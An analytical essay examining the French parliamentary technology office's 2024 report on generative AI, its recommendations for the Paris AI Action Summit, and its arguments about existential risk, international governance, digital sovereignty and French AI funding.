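# France's 2024 parliamentary report "ChatGPT, et après ?" and its call for AI summits to look beyond risk

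## The parliamentary office, its report and the AI summits before Paris

The Parliamentary Office for the Evaluation of Scientific and Technological Choices (OPECST in French, usually called "the Office" by parliamentarians) is a body of deputies and senators that informs the French Parliament about science and technology. On 28 November 2024 it adopted *ChatGPT, et après ?* ("ChatGPT, and then what?"), a report on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content on request. France was then preparing to host the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, the third in a series of international meetings that the United Kingdom began in 2023. Five of the report's 18 recommendations concerned the summit, and the first of these was that it should stop focusing exclusively on risk.

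That complaint is about the two earlier summits, at Bletchley Park and in Seoul, whose texts are broader than the French report's account of them. Plans for a wider agenda in Paris were also well advanced before the Office voted.

### The Office

Parliament set up the Office by a law of 8 July 1983, which both chambers passed unanimously. In a brochure on its own history, OPECST (2023) traces the decision to debates over the space programme, a national cable plan and, above all, nuclear power. Members of Parliament had realised during those debates that they could not judge the government's choices independently, and they wanted their own assessment body.

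Eighteen deputies and eighteen senators sit on the Office, a joint membership that the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, describes as unusual within Parliament. The political groups share the seats in proportion to their size, and the presidency alternates between the chambers every three years, according to OPECST's *Office parlementaire d'évaluation des choix scientifiques et technologiques* (2019). Only parliamentary bodies can ask the Office for a study. The Office had adopted nearly 240 reports by its fortieth anniversary in 2023.

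Stéphane Piednoir, the senator who presides over the Office, opened the meeting of 28 November 2024 by reminding his colleagues that their reports must reach the broadest possible scientific consensus. He added that party positions belong in committee or on the floor of each chamber, according to the minutes, OPECST's *Examen du rapport « ChatGPT, et après ? »* (2024). The rule makes sense for a body that includes all the main political groups, since a report that only one side would sign is of little use to the others. But Piednoir was talking about scientific data. Choosing what an international summit should discuss is a political decision, and agreement about how language models work will not settle it.

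### How the report came about

In July 2023 the bureaus (governing boards) of the National Assembly and the Senate both asked the Office to study new developments in AI. Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin (2024) call this exceptional in *ChatGPT, et après ?* and explain it partly as a show of support for the Office on its fortieth anniversary. The presidents of the two chambers, Yaël Braun-Pivet and Gérard Larcher, signed the letters of request.

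On 26 October 2023 the Office appointed four rapporteurs. A rapporteur is a member of parliament who investigates a subject, writes the report and defends it before colleagues. The Office chose two deputies and two senators, two women and two men, from four political camps:

- Alexandre Sabatou, a deputy of the far-right Rassemblement National
- Huguette Tiegna, a deputy of President Emmanuel Macron's party, Renaissance
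- Patrick Chaize, a senator of the conservative Les Républicains
- Corinne Narassiguin, a Socialist senator

Macron dissolved the National Assembly in June 2024, and Tiegna lost her seat in the July election. Only sitting members may present or sign the Office's reports, so the cover lists three names, without hers. Piednoir thanked her for her work on the report.

The Office had reported on AI once before, in March 2017. That report, by the deputy Claude de Ganay and the senator Dominique Gillot, called for AI to be "maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée" (controlled, useful and demystified). Its 15 proposals included safe and transparent algorithms, a national institute for AI ethics, European industrial champions and training at every level. De Ganay and Gillot regarded truly intelligent machines as a long-term concern, but thought the question of how to align such machines' values with human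 morality should be asked immediately. The 2024 rapporteurs quote them on this with approval. De Ganay and Gillot also expected their advice to become outdated and wanted Parliament to revisit it as the science advanced.

Within months of the first report, in 2017, researchers at Google published the Transformer, the design most language models still use. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The new rapporteurs therefore limited themselves to what had changed since the first report. They held a long series of hearings and in April 2024 spent a week in New York, Washington and San Francisco, where they met members of Congress, White House staff and people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. They also heard from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the field, who disagree strongly about how dangerous AI may become.

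The result runs to some 380 pages in three parts, which the three remaining rapporteurs divided among themselves when they presented it.

Chaize covered the technology. This part runs from the 1956 Dartmouth summer school, where the field got its name, to current generative systems. It ends with the AI value chain, the stages of producing AI from energy and chips through data centres and models to applications. The rapporteurs count about ten.

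Narassiguin covered the political, economic, cultural and scientific stakes. Much of this part concerns digital sovereignty, a country's ability to build and control the digital technology it depends on. It also covers disinformation, cyberattacks, jobs, energy use, copyright and the French language. About a dozen pages deal with three ideas important to the argument over summits. General AI is a system that can do any cognitive task a human can do. The singularity, as the rapporteurs use the word, is the point at which general AI surpasses humans in all their abilities. Existential risk is the risk that humanity is destroyed or permanently loses most of its potential.

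Sabatou covered governance. In this part, the rapporteurs compare French policy with 17 other strategies (they say "nearly 20"), six in the European Union and eleven elsewhere, including those of the United States, China, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. They also discuss the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation, which sets duties according to how risky a use of AI is and adds rules for general-purpose models. They then describe about ten separate projects for governing AI worldwide, run by the United Nations, the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies), the G7, the Council of Europe, China and others. Sabatou told the Office that ten was too many. The AI safety summits come last on the list.

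### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government held the first summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where Alan Turing and others broke German codes during the Second World War. It kept the meeting small, at around 100 participants, and the subject narrow. That subject was "frontier AI", which means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. An introduction written beforehand, the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), sets out five objectives:

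- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need to act
- a process for further international collaboration on its safety
- measures that individual organisations should take to make it safer
- areas for joint safety research, including how to evaluate what models can do and new standards to support governance
- a demonstration that safe development will let people use AI for good around the world

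Four of the five are about risk, and the fifth is about the benefits that safety would make possible. The organisers narrowed the focus on risk further to misuse, such as someone using a model to help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems whose aims may not match human intentions.

The British organisers also explained why they left other problems off the agenda. They considered misinformation, discrimination and mass automation real problems, but did not want a new summit to duplicate work already under way in other forums, including the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process. Those forums may not have been equipped for the work, but dividing it this way did not imply that only extreme risks deserved attention. The exclusive focus on risk therefore applied to the meeting, not to British policy as a whole.

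Twenty-eight countries, including France, the United States and China, agreed the summit's main text together with the European Union. The UK Government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) opens with the "enormous global opportunities" of AI in areas such as health, education, science and clean energy. It then turns to everyday risks such as bias, privacy and deceptive content, which the signatories call critically important, and only afterwards to frontier AI. There the governments cite misuse and "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They are most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and see a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also recommend proportionate, pro-innovation regulation and support for developing countries. Their agenda for frontier risk is to build a common scientific understanding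 of the dangers and write national policies in light of them.

The French rapporteurs read the Bletchley declaration as rather pessimistic and write that it recognised existential risks to humanity. That goes further than the governments did, since the word "existential" appears nowhere in the declaration. Catastrophic harm through loss of control does cover some of the same ground, and one of the summit's round tables discussed existential risk, according to a digest by the legal scholar Florence G'sell that the rapporteurs cite. But a reader who knows the declaration only from the French report would take it for a warning about the end of humanity, and would probably not expect it to start with opportunities and include a paragraph on fairness and privacy.

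The summit's second agreement covered safety testing. Ten countries and the European Union endorsed it, alongside companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the French firm Mistral. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records their agreement to work together on testing new models before and after release. Developers remain responsible for their own testing. Governments accept a growing role in ensuring that outsiders also test models, and plan to invest in the skills they need for this; Britain launched its AI Safety Institute for the purpose. The rapporteurs rightly point out that the agreement is not legally binding. They add that the signatories chose to concentrate on national security rather than on harm from everyday use. The statement does put national security first, but it lists safety and "societal risks" beside it each time.

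Bletchley also led to a "State of the Science" report on what frontier AI can do and what risks it brings. Ministers told the UK Parliament that Yoshua Bengio would lead it. Bengio described it to the French rapporteurs as a sort of equivalent, for AI, of the international panel of climate scientists, and they say 75 experts from 30 countries took part. The first version was ready for the next summit. As Sabatou and colleagues summarise it, the report covered fraud, disinformation, biased decisions, job losses and loss of control, and took AI's benefits for health, science and the economy seriously. The experts stressed uncertainty most. They thought future progress could be anywhere from slow to extremely fast, and that testing methods could reduce some of the dangers but not all of them.

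### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the United Kingdom held the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, partly by video. Its best-known result is a set of promises by 16 companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and the Chinese firm Zhipu. According to the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company agreed to publish a framework for measuring the risks of its most advanced models. The framework must include the threshold at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and how the company will stay below it. If it cannot, the company will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies were to define these thresholds before the summit in France, so the Paris organisers had unfinished work on safety to deal with, whatever else they put on the programme.

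The promises are voluntary. Bengio welcomed them but said regulation would have to follow. The governments also agreed to link their national safety institutes in a network. Experts from nine countries and the European Union held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, shortly before the Office voted on its report.

The political text of the Seoul summit had already started to move away from the safety agenda that the rapporteurs had in mind. In the UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders of ten countries and the European Union treat safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals" that international discussions should take up together. They also mention linguistic diversity, the environmental cost of AI infrastructure and the digital divide between countries. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed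 a separate statement the next day, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The rapporteurs' pages on Seoul cover Bengio's report, the company promises, further research on severe risks and the institute network. They leave out the declaration's wider scope, although it was the best precedent the rapporteurs could have cited for what they wanted from Paris.

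Six months before the Office voted, the leaders at Seoul called their next gathering the "AI Action Summit", a name that no longer included the word "safety".

### The five themes for Paris

Macron appointed Anne Bouverot, who had co-chaired a government commission on AI, as his special envoy for the Paris summit. According to the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *AI Action Summit* (2025), more than 800 people from companies, universities and associations joined preparatory groups that met regularly from the summer of 2024. In November 2024 the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research (2024) was inviting researchers and entrepreneurs to submit projects under the five headings that the French presidency had published on its website. *A summit to act on Artificial Intelligence*, from Campus France, the agency that promotes French universities abroad, gives the presidency's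 plans for each heading.

| Theme | What the organisers planned |
|---|---|
| Public interest AI | Cheaper models, access to data that respects individual freedoms, wider access to computing power, training of talent worldwide |
| Future of work | Better understanding of how AI changes jobs and training; uses that help productivity, skills and well-being at work |
| Innovation and culture | How to share value with creators and rights holders; cultural and linguistic diversity |
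| Trust in AI | Information manipulation, cybersecurity, control of the more serious risks, standards for measuring them |
| Global governance of AI | A scientific consensus on AI and its effects, common technical and auditing standards, closer alignment of national policies |

Safety in the Bletchley sense still appears in the fourth row, alongside disinformation and cybersecurity. *From Safety to Action*, an outside commentary from Tech Policy Press, also concluded from the programme that the earlier discussions would continue under "Trust in AI", which was no longer the central pillar of the event.

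The rapporteurs already knew that the summit would be organised by theme and would not deal only with safety, and they call this good news in the report. Their first recommendation builds on the five themes and asks France to get participants to endorse the broader approach in a final declaration that would carry over to later summits. The Élysée had decided to widen the agenda, with support from a text that France and ten other signatories had agreed in Seoul.

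## Why the rapporteurs wanted a summit agenda wider than risk

In recommendation 1, the rapporteurs ask the Paris summit to recognise the principle of a cross-cutting approach to AI that treats work, culture, education, sovereignty, governance and safety together. They also ask it to give up an approach focused "exclusively" on risk.

The organisers had already broadened the programme, so Sabatou and colleagues concentrate on using the final declaration to make the change last. They also want to amend two of the five themes, adding education to the culture theme and digital sovereignty to the public interest AI theme, which would be renamed "digital sovereignty and the general interest".

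The rapporteurs consider it very uncertain that existential risks will ever materialise, and write that these questions should not take up too large a share of the Paris summit or later ones. They want governments to deal with more direct problems, because AI systems already pose "real and certain" risks. Recommendation 1 does not list these, but the rapporteurs describe many elsewhere, including deepfakes, disinformation on a new scale, cyberattacks, growing demand for energy and water, and a drift towards American culture and a single way of thinking. So although the title contrasts risk with a broader view of AI, the text under it mostly contrasts existential risks with current ones, which is easier to defend than a call to talk less about risk.

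The passage is easy to miss because the rapporteurs left it out of the summary at the front of their report, and Sabatou did not mention it when he presented the recommendation to the Office. Narassiguin came closest to it that morning when she said, in reply to a question, that existential risk attracts a lot of attention but that she thought the other risks were more urgent, according to OPECST's minutes.

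The rapporteurs go further in recommendation 9, on teaching AI to schoolchildren, students, workers and the general public. It calls for promoting a "scientifically enlightened and rather optimistic" view of AI, such as Yann LeCun's. They add that general AI remains improbable for now and that existential risk is not a priority, even if it echoes catastrophes familiar from science fiction and film. The summary omits this too. Demystifying AI, which the Office had wanted since 2017, is a modest aim. Promoting one side of an open dispute between leading researchers is a much bigger step, and an odd one for a body whose president asks it to seek the broadest possible scientific consensus.

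### From general AI to existential risk

In the chapter on general AI and the singularity, the rapporteurs explain why they rank existential risk so low. They reason in steps, each of which they consider less likely than the one before.

The rapporteurs think general AI is possible in the medium or long term but far from certain. Several results from 2023 and 2024 impressed them. A Google DeepMind model solved an open mathematical problem whose solution was not in its training data. GPT-4 could pass the American bar exam. During a test, Anthropic's Claude 3 generated an unprompted comment that it was being tested. The rapporteurs also quote Stephen Hawking, who wrote in 2014 that no law of physics prevents particles from computing better than a human brain does. But they stress that current systems reason by induction from statistics. They cite the computer scientist Gérard Berry, who compares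 general AI to the perfect storage of electricity, which people keep hoping for despite repeated disappointment. They find no rational analysis to support the claims of Ray Kurzweil, Elon Musk and Sam Altman that general AI is almost imminent.

The rapporteurs write that general AI becomes "fairly probable" if the "scaling laws" hold, meaning that models keep improving as developers add computing power and data. At the hearings, Siméon Campos of the organisation SaferAI showed them a chart that extended the growth of language models to 2032. But they call the laws a conjecture and think progress may plateau. A slowdown was a reasonable guess at the time. LeCun and other researchers, including Gary Marcus and Oren Etzioni, had been predicting for years that progress would hit a wall. On 9 November 2024, less than three weeks before the Office voted, the news site The Information reported,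 citing OpenAI employees, that the company's next model was improving much less than earlier ones had. Altman replied a few days later that there was no wall.

The rapporteurs consider the singularity possible but less probable than general AI, and an existential risk arising from the singularity less probable still. They add that nobody can say with certainty that the risk exists. They give no figures for these probabilities.

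### Three camps of experts

The rapporteurs then sort the people who argue about general AI into techno-pessimists, moderate pessimists and techno-optimists.

The rapporteurs define techno-pessimists as people who believe that AI certainly poses an existential risk. They include the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Musk, and the physicist Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns on such dangers. They say this camp wants to respond with a moratorium on AI research and with transhumanism, a movement that wants to improve human beings through technology, for instance by connecting brains to computers.

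Moderate pessimists argue that nobody can rule out general AI, because when Google's researchers published the Transformer in 2017, nobody imagined what ChatGPT would do by 2024. They think governments ought to prepare for general AI because its consequences would be so large. Yoshua Bengio, the leading example, described himself to the rapporteurs as "agnostic" about general AI. The rapporteurs find his position better founded scientifically than techno-pessimism but object that it still assumes an existential risk. This objection is weak, since people often take precautions against things they do not assume will happen.

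Techno-optimists expect general AI to stay out of reach for now. LeCun, whom the rapporteurs met at New York University, thinks current systems lack common sense, a grasp of time and the physical world, complex planning and the ability to act on goals of their own. He sees no obstacle to general AI in the long run, but doubts that the Transformer brings it much closer. Optimists accept that AI carries risks, and would deal with the tangible ones that researchers already encounter. The rapporteurs like this view partly because it lends itself to pragmatic regulation and, in their words, "realistic" political action. It may well do so, but that does not make it more likely to be correct.

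### Transhumanism and commercial motives

The report's harshest pages are about the techno-pessimists. The rapporteurs argue that the choice between a moratorium and transhumanism is false. They think the two ideas belong together and lead people towards transhumanist solutions.

Two witnesses gave the rapporteurs material to argue for a wider agenda. One, Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a professor and AI specialist, accused the big technology companies of double talk. He said that warning about AI lets them sell other products alongside it, such as the brain implants of Musk's company Neuralink, which are supposed to keep humans competitive. He compared this with IBM, which announced that it was giving up facial recognition research on ethical grounds and then signed a contract with the United Kingdom to develop the technology.

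Laurent Alexandre, an entrepreneur and essayist, pointed the rapporteurs to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, which he thought made the motives for a moratorium clear, since Musk's own AI company, xAI, had to catch up. Alexandre also described four possible futures if general AI arrives. Humanity could resign itself to being overtaken, ban AI, confine it to a digital world with no power over the physical one, or enhance human brains to keep pace. He thought the last most likely. The rapporteurs class Alexandre himself as close to the techno-pessimists, even though his remarks about the moratorium count against that camp.

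The rapporteurs conclude from this that techno-pessimism is "sometimes" a disguise for transhumanism. They have a case with Musk, who told a congress of neurosurgeons in October 2024 that he wanted "human-AI symbiosis" through implants. Narassiguin also reminded the Office that Musk had called for a moratorium while investing massively to overtake his competitors. But by the end of the section, the rapporteurs drop the "sometimes" and write of protecting citizens from a techno-pessimism that rests on transhumanist beliefs and has no scientific basis.

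A speaker's motives do not refute what he says. Musk could want to slow down his rivals and still be right that general AI would be dangerous. Motives do matter when the public has to take someone's word, but then everyone's motives matter, including LeCun's. He worked for Meta, which had a great deal to lose from strict rules on AI. The rapporteurs mention his employer but never ask whether it affected his optimism. Ganascia's story about IBM is evidence that companies can be insincere about ethics, but it is irrelevant to whether general AI could escape control.

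The rapporteurs treat Campos's testimony strangely. They use his chart as part of the evidence that general AI is plausible, and they note that he is optimistic about the short-term benefits of AI. They then report that he fears for his life in the coming years and thinks AI will probably cause his death, but they do not give his reasons, so his fear reads as a personal confession. It appears beside Alexandre's scenarios and just before a long box on the history of transhumanism, though nothing they report of his testimony is transhumanist.

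Bengio is a bigger problem for the argument. The rapporteurs name him among the signatories of the pause letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. They treat the letter as a techno-pessimist cause, yet four pages later they present him as a model moderate. Mila, the Quebec AI institute he founded, confirms that he signed in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The signatories wrote that AI systems with human-competitive intelligence "can pose" serious threats, which falls well short of certainty. In Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, Bengio explained that he signed because progress had accelerated unexpectedly, and that he probably would not have signed a year earlier. So someone can want a pause without being certain of doom or having any interest in brain implants.

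The rapporteurs also describe the letter too broadly, as a call for a moratorium on AI research. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers explain that they wanted a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4, and that other research and existing products could continue. Apart from the question of motives, Narassiguin also told the Office that a moratorium is illusory because any company on the planet can invest in AI.

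The rapporteurs also make factual mistakes about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They place it at the University of Berkeley and write that Kurzweil directed it. MIRI is an independent non-profit in the city of Berkeley, founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, and Kurzweil never ran it. He did help start its conference, the Singularity Summit, in 2006. The institute later sold the conference and its old name to the group behind Singularity University, which may explain the confusion.

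The error helps the rapporteurs' argument because it puts an enthusiast for merging with machines in charge of an organisation that, by January 2024, wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Transhumanism and concern about AI risk do share some history. Yudkowsky first set out to speed up AI, and Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. But that history is poor evidence about the arguments these people make now.

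### The case at its strongest

Recommendation 1 does not depend on any of this. A summit lasts two days and produces one declaration, so time spent on one subject is taken from others. Deepfakes and cyberattacks already hurt people, and governments have at least some tools against them. Experts disagree deeply about general AI, and in November 2024 there were serious reports of a slowdown in AI progress. It is therefore reasonable to keep a speculative danger from crowding out known ones, especially as the rapporteurs ask only that it not take "too large" a share, and Bengio could accept most of this argument.

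The rapporteurs' claim is narrower than the common complaint that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out that complaint premise by premise in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. One premise is that such talk drives hype and investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that fear of extinction caused this and think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. More money could also pay for work on current problems. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so he has a side in this debate, but anyone can check the reasoning. A summit, unlike public debate in general, has fixed hours. Someone still has to decide how to divide them, and the rapporteurs rely on their ranking of probabilities to do so.

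### What the ranking can settle

The ranking itself is sound as far as it goes. If a catastrophe requires general AI and then the singularity, its probability is a product:

P(catastrophe) = P(general AI) × P(singularity, given general AI) × P(catastrophe, given the singularity)

A product of probabilities is never larger than any of its factors, so the catastrophe is at most as likely as the singularity, and the singularity is at most as likely as general AI. The figures below are invented, and every row is consistent with the rapporteurs' order.

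| Outlook | General AI | Singularity, given general AI | Catastrophe, given the singularity | Catastrophe overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 20% | 20% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Middling | 50% | 40% | 10% | 2% |
| Alarmed | 80% | 70% | 30% | about 17% |

The results differ by a factor of more than eighty, and "less likely still" is compatible with all of them. Even the sceptical figure, a 1 in 500 chance that everyone dies, means an expected loss of 16 million lives in a population of eight billion. Many people distrust this kind of multiplication, with some reason, because anyone who may invent a small probability and attach an enormous loss to it can justify almost anything. The rapporteurs could have raised that objection, but they would still have needed some estimate of the risk, and some view of what a summit could do about it, before deciding how much time on it was too much.

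Certainty is not a good way to choose between these issues either. Human extinction is less certain than the energy use of data centres, but governments routinely prepare for unlikely disasters. The Office grew largely out of debates about nuclear power, where authorities plan for the worst accidents even though they are rare.

The chain also leaves out some routes to disaster. Swoboda and colleagues describe one that needs neither general AI nor a singularity, in which people use AI to make biological or chemical weapons. They cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers turned a drug-design system into one that generated thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. Whether such weapons could kill everyone is debatable, but if routes like this added one percentage point, the middling total would rise from 2% to about 3%.

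The starting point is general AI. In their chapter on it, the rapporteurs call it fairly probable if the scaling laws hold, but in recommendation 9 they call it improbable for now. Both statements can be true if "for now" means the next few years, or if the laws will probably fail, which the chapter does not establish. If "fairly probable" means 70%, the overall chance of general AI can be 10% only if the laws have at most about a one in seven chance of holding, even ignoring other routes to general AI. Sabatou himself told the Office that the apparent slowdown might not be one, because better architectures and algorithms could make up for it.

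In the Office's 2017 report, which the rapporteurs praised, de Ganay and Gillot thought general AI was some way off but still wanted work on alignment to start at once. So if the rapporteurs only meant that general AI was distant, their praise for that report counts against giving general AI a low priority.

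## Sovereignty, innovation and regulation in the other recommendations

Four more recommendations were for the Paris summit, and the remaining 13 were for the French government. Most of them are about who makes the rules for AI, who builds it, and how much say France will have in either.

### One United Nations agency

Sabatou and colleagues want a single organisation, the United Nations, to govern AI worldwide, because they think no other body has full legitimacy among states. In recommendation 2 they propose a new specialised UN agency that would coordinate regulation between countries and work on the global digital divide. In recommendation 3 they ask for rules that cover every stage of AI, and borrow a four-part breakdown from the OECD: the context, the input data, the model, and the tasks that lead to its output. Regulators would look at how developers design, train and adjust a model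 as well as how people use it.

Recommendation 4 is to set up a European AI programme with at least France, Germany, the Netherlands, Italy and Spain. The rapporteurs complain that governments have had this idea since 2017 but done nothing concrete about it. Recommendation 5 is to add a deputy and a senator to the summit's steering committee.

Piednoir asked whether the UN plan was realistic and how long it would take. According to OPECST's minutes, Narassiguin replied that no binding framework would emerge in the short term, partly because China and the United States have conflicting interests.

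Her forecast has held up. The UN General Assembly established a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance in August 2025, but neither can impose rules. The rapporteurs date both to September 2024, when member states had only agreed in principle to create them. On 23 November 2026, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still urging member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

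Guterres told the Security Council the next day that the panel gives all countries the same evidence and the dialogue gives each a voice. He wanted governments to use both to agree on shared baselines for the most advanced systems and shared ways to verify risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. An agency like the one the rapporteurs proposed could do much of this work. But most of the companies it would have to deal with are American, and in September 2026 President Donald Trump had several top executives sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

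### The fear of becoming a "digital colony"

The rapporteurs borrow the phrase "colonie numérique", used by the senator Catherine Morin-Desailly in 2013, to describe a country that buys its technology from dominant foreign powers and matters to them only as a market. Narassiguin told the Office that the European Union was relying on regulation, which could not make up for the size and head start of the United States and China. Recommendation 6 therefore calls for an autonomous French or European industry along the whole AI value chain. The rapporteurs do not expect it to rival the two leaders, but they would rather have good AI at home than very good AI abroad.

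"ChatGPT, et après ?" describes France as an intermediate power that still has a chance. It cites a *Harvard Business Review* index that scores countries on innovation, capital, rules and data. The United States scores 90.7 and China 68.5, while France is just above the average, level with countries such as Germany, Canada and Japan.

The figures for the value chain are worse. Drawing on work by the consultancy McKinsey, Sabatou and colleagues write that Europe leads in only one link, chip etching, thanks to the Dutch company ASML. European companies still compete in models, applications and services, but they have less than 5% of the market in raw materials, processor design, chip manufacturing, cloud infrastructure and supercomputers.

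The rapporteurs compare the computing power of the public supercomputer Jean Zay with that of Colossus, which belongs to Musk's company xAI. Jean Zay was due to have 1,456 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2024. Colossus had 100,000, about 69 times as many, and xAI planned to double that within months. At the rapporteurs' prices of $30,000 to $70,000 a chip, Jean Zay's H100s would cost $44 million to $102 million, and the 200,000 chips planned for Colossus would cost $6 billion to $14 billion.

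This comparison is a little unfair, because Jean Zay also has 2,248 older Nvidia processors and, as a machine for public research, does not represent all the computing power that French companies can use. It is also odd evidence for autonomy. Nvidia is American, so French researchers would depend just as much on a foreign supplier if Jean Zay were 69 times larger, even though they could do far more with it.

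### A French industry or European niches

Sabatou and Narassiguin disagreed openly about how to become less dependent. Narassiguin thought sovereignty made more sense at the European level, with France as strong as possible within Europe. She said that the Americans are too far ahead in some areas and that France should look for niches, as the Dutch did when they realised they could not compete with OpenAI or Nvidia. She gave simpler, specialised systems for health as an example.

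Sabatou wanted France to do as much as it could by itself. He reminded his colleagues that France had invented the TGV high-speed train and was among the first countries to build very good nuclear power stations. He said that if France were starting on nuclear power in 2024, people would probably claim it could not manage alone. He also favoured European cooperation and cited Airbus as proof that it can work. Narassiguin thought AI was changing too quickly to plan an "Airbus of AI". Salmon agreed with her that Europe was the right scale.

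The words "French or European" in recommendation 6 allowed all of them to vote for it. The rapporteurs' evidence favours Narassiguin, since the one link in the chain where Europe leads is a niche filled by a Dutch company. A niche gives a country useful bargaining power but not autonomy, because the country still buys most of its chips and cloud services from others. An industry that covers the whole chain would need to grow from under 5% in five separate links, and the rapporteurs do not estimate the cost.

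Narassiguin said that Mistral, the leading French developer of language models, had slipped in recent rankings and that France should support it without relying on it alone. Sabatou worried that foreign investors were taking a growing share of the company with each funding round. He suggested a sovereign fund for new technology that would draw on household savings, like the Livret A, a popular French savings account. In September 2025 the Dutch company ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral and became its largest shareholder. The investment meets Narassiguin's standard of European sovereignty, but it is also the kind of foreign ownership that worried Sabatou.

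Later French debate about dependence has followed similar lines. In *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective*, Puel (2026) looks for a middle way between the illusion of total sovereignty and accepting subordination, which is close to Narassiguin's position. The Green deputy Cyrielle Chatelain led a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital vulnerabilities, which published its findings in July 2026. In *Les conclusions de 6 mois d'enquête sur nos vulnérabilités numériques*, she calls for an open and decentralised French and European model built on digital commons, which are shared resources that no single company owns. She thinks effective alternatives to the American giants already exist, but the market shares cited by the rapporteurs make that hard to believe for AI chips.

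### Targets, money and someone in charge

The remaining 12 recommendations are about what the French state should do.

| Purpose | What the rapporteurs recommend |
|---|---|
| Public policy | Targets, funding and evaluation (7); leadership at the highest level (8); regional AI networks (12); regular monitoring by the Office (18) |
| Education and work | AI training for pupils, students, workers and the public (9); lifelong training and studies of AI's effects (10); talks between the state, employers and unions (11) |
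| Research and standards | Revival of the Confiance.ai programme (13); more varied public research (14); a stronger French role in technical standards (15) |
| Culture | Control of French cultural data and new French-language datasets (16); copyright reform (17) |

Sabatou and colleagues write that the existing strategy, which Macron launched in 2018 to make France a world leader in AI, has no real objectives and nobody in charge. Its national coordinator works in a small team inside the economy ministry. Three people had held the post by 2024, and it had stood empty for months each time one left. The rapporteurs want the coordinator to report to the prime minister. They also want France to abandon the "Start-up Nation" policy, which they consider elitist. One of their witnesses, the entrepreneur Tariq Krim, complained that the policy left France's fastest-growing technology companies with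 no prospect except a sale to an American buyer.

The Cour des comptes, the national audit court, had reviewed the strategy in April 2023 and found that France ranked tenth among 47 countries for the number of AI publications in 2021, but 44th after adjusting for the size of its economy. The court also thought the state was spreading its money too thinly.

In March 2024 the government's AI Commission, which Bouverot co-chaired, proposed spending €27 billion over five years. The rapporteurs compare this with the €400 million that Macron announced two months later for nine centres of excellence. The first figure is nearly 70 times the second, but it covers much more. The Commission's plan includes €7.7 billion for semiconductors, €5.5 billion for digital public services and €3 billion for health data, while the €400 million pays for one measure within a larger strategy. The second phase of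 that strategy, from 2021 to 2025, had a budget of about €2.2 billion. The Commission's proposal was still roughly 12 times that, and the rapporteurs did not expect the government to fund it.

The rapporteurs asked for something much cheaper. The Confiance.ai programme brought researchers together with energy, defence, transport and manufacturing companies to develop methods for building AI that industry can trust. It cost €45 million over four years and ended in 2024. The state paid €15 million of this, or €3.75 million a year. The rapporteurs argue that this was only 1% of what the Commission proposed, which they give as €37 billion, although their table says €27 billion. The state's annual contribution was actually about 0.07% of the annual spending the Commission proposed. Their 1% figure makes the programme look far more expensive than it was, which weakens their case.

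In recommendation 14, the rapporteurs ask public researchers not to concentrate on the Transformer just because ChatGPT has made it fashionable. They want some research to continue on symbolic AI, which follows explicit logical rules, and on combining it with neural networks. This is a reasonable use of public money even if Transformers keep improving, because private laboratories already spend heavily on them.

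Much more money has since come from outside the state. On the eve of the Paris summit, Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, mostly for data centres. Investors from the United Arab Emirates and Canada promised a large part of it. The investment will add computing power in France, but foreign-owned data centres that use American chips do little to give France the ownership and control that the "digital colony" argument was about.

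Political leadership has become somewhat stronger. In 2024 the rapporteurs welcomed the appointment of a secretary of state for AI and digital affairs as a first, symbolic step. By November 2026 a higher-ranking minister delegate, Anne Le Hénanff, was responsible for both subjects. The Senate questioned her about the government's AI strategy on 4 November, according to Molierac (2026), in *Souveraineté et emplois*. The Cour des comptes reviewed the strategy again in November 2025. It saw progress but still wanted better coordination between ministries, so the weakness behind recommendation 8 remained. As for recommendation 18, the Office returned to AI with a hearing in 2026.

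### Schools, jobs and the French language

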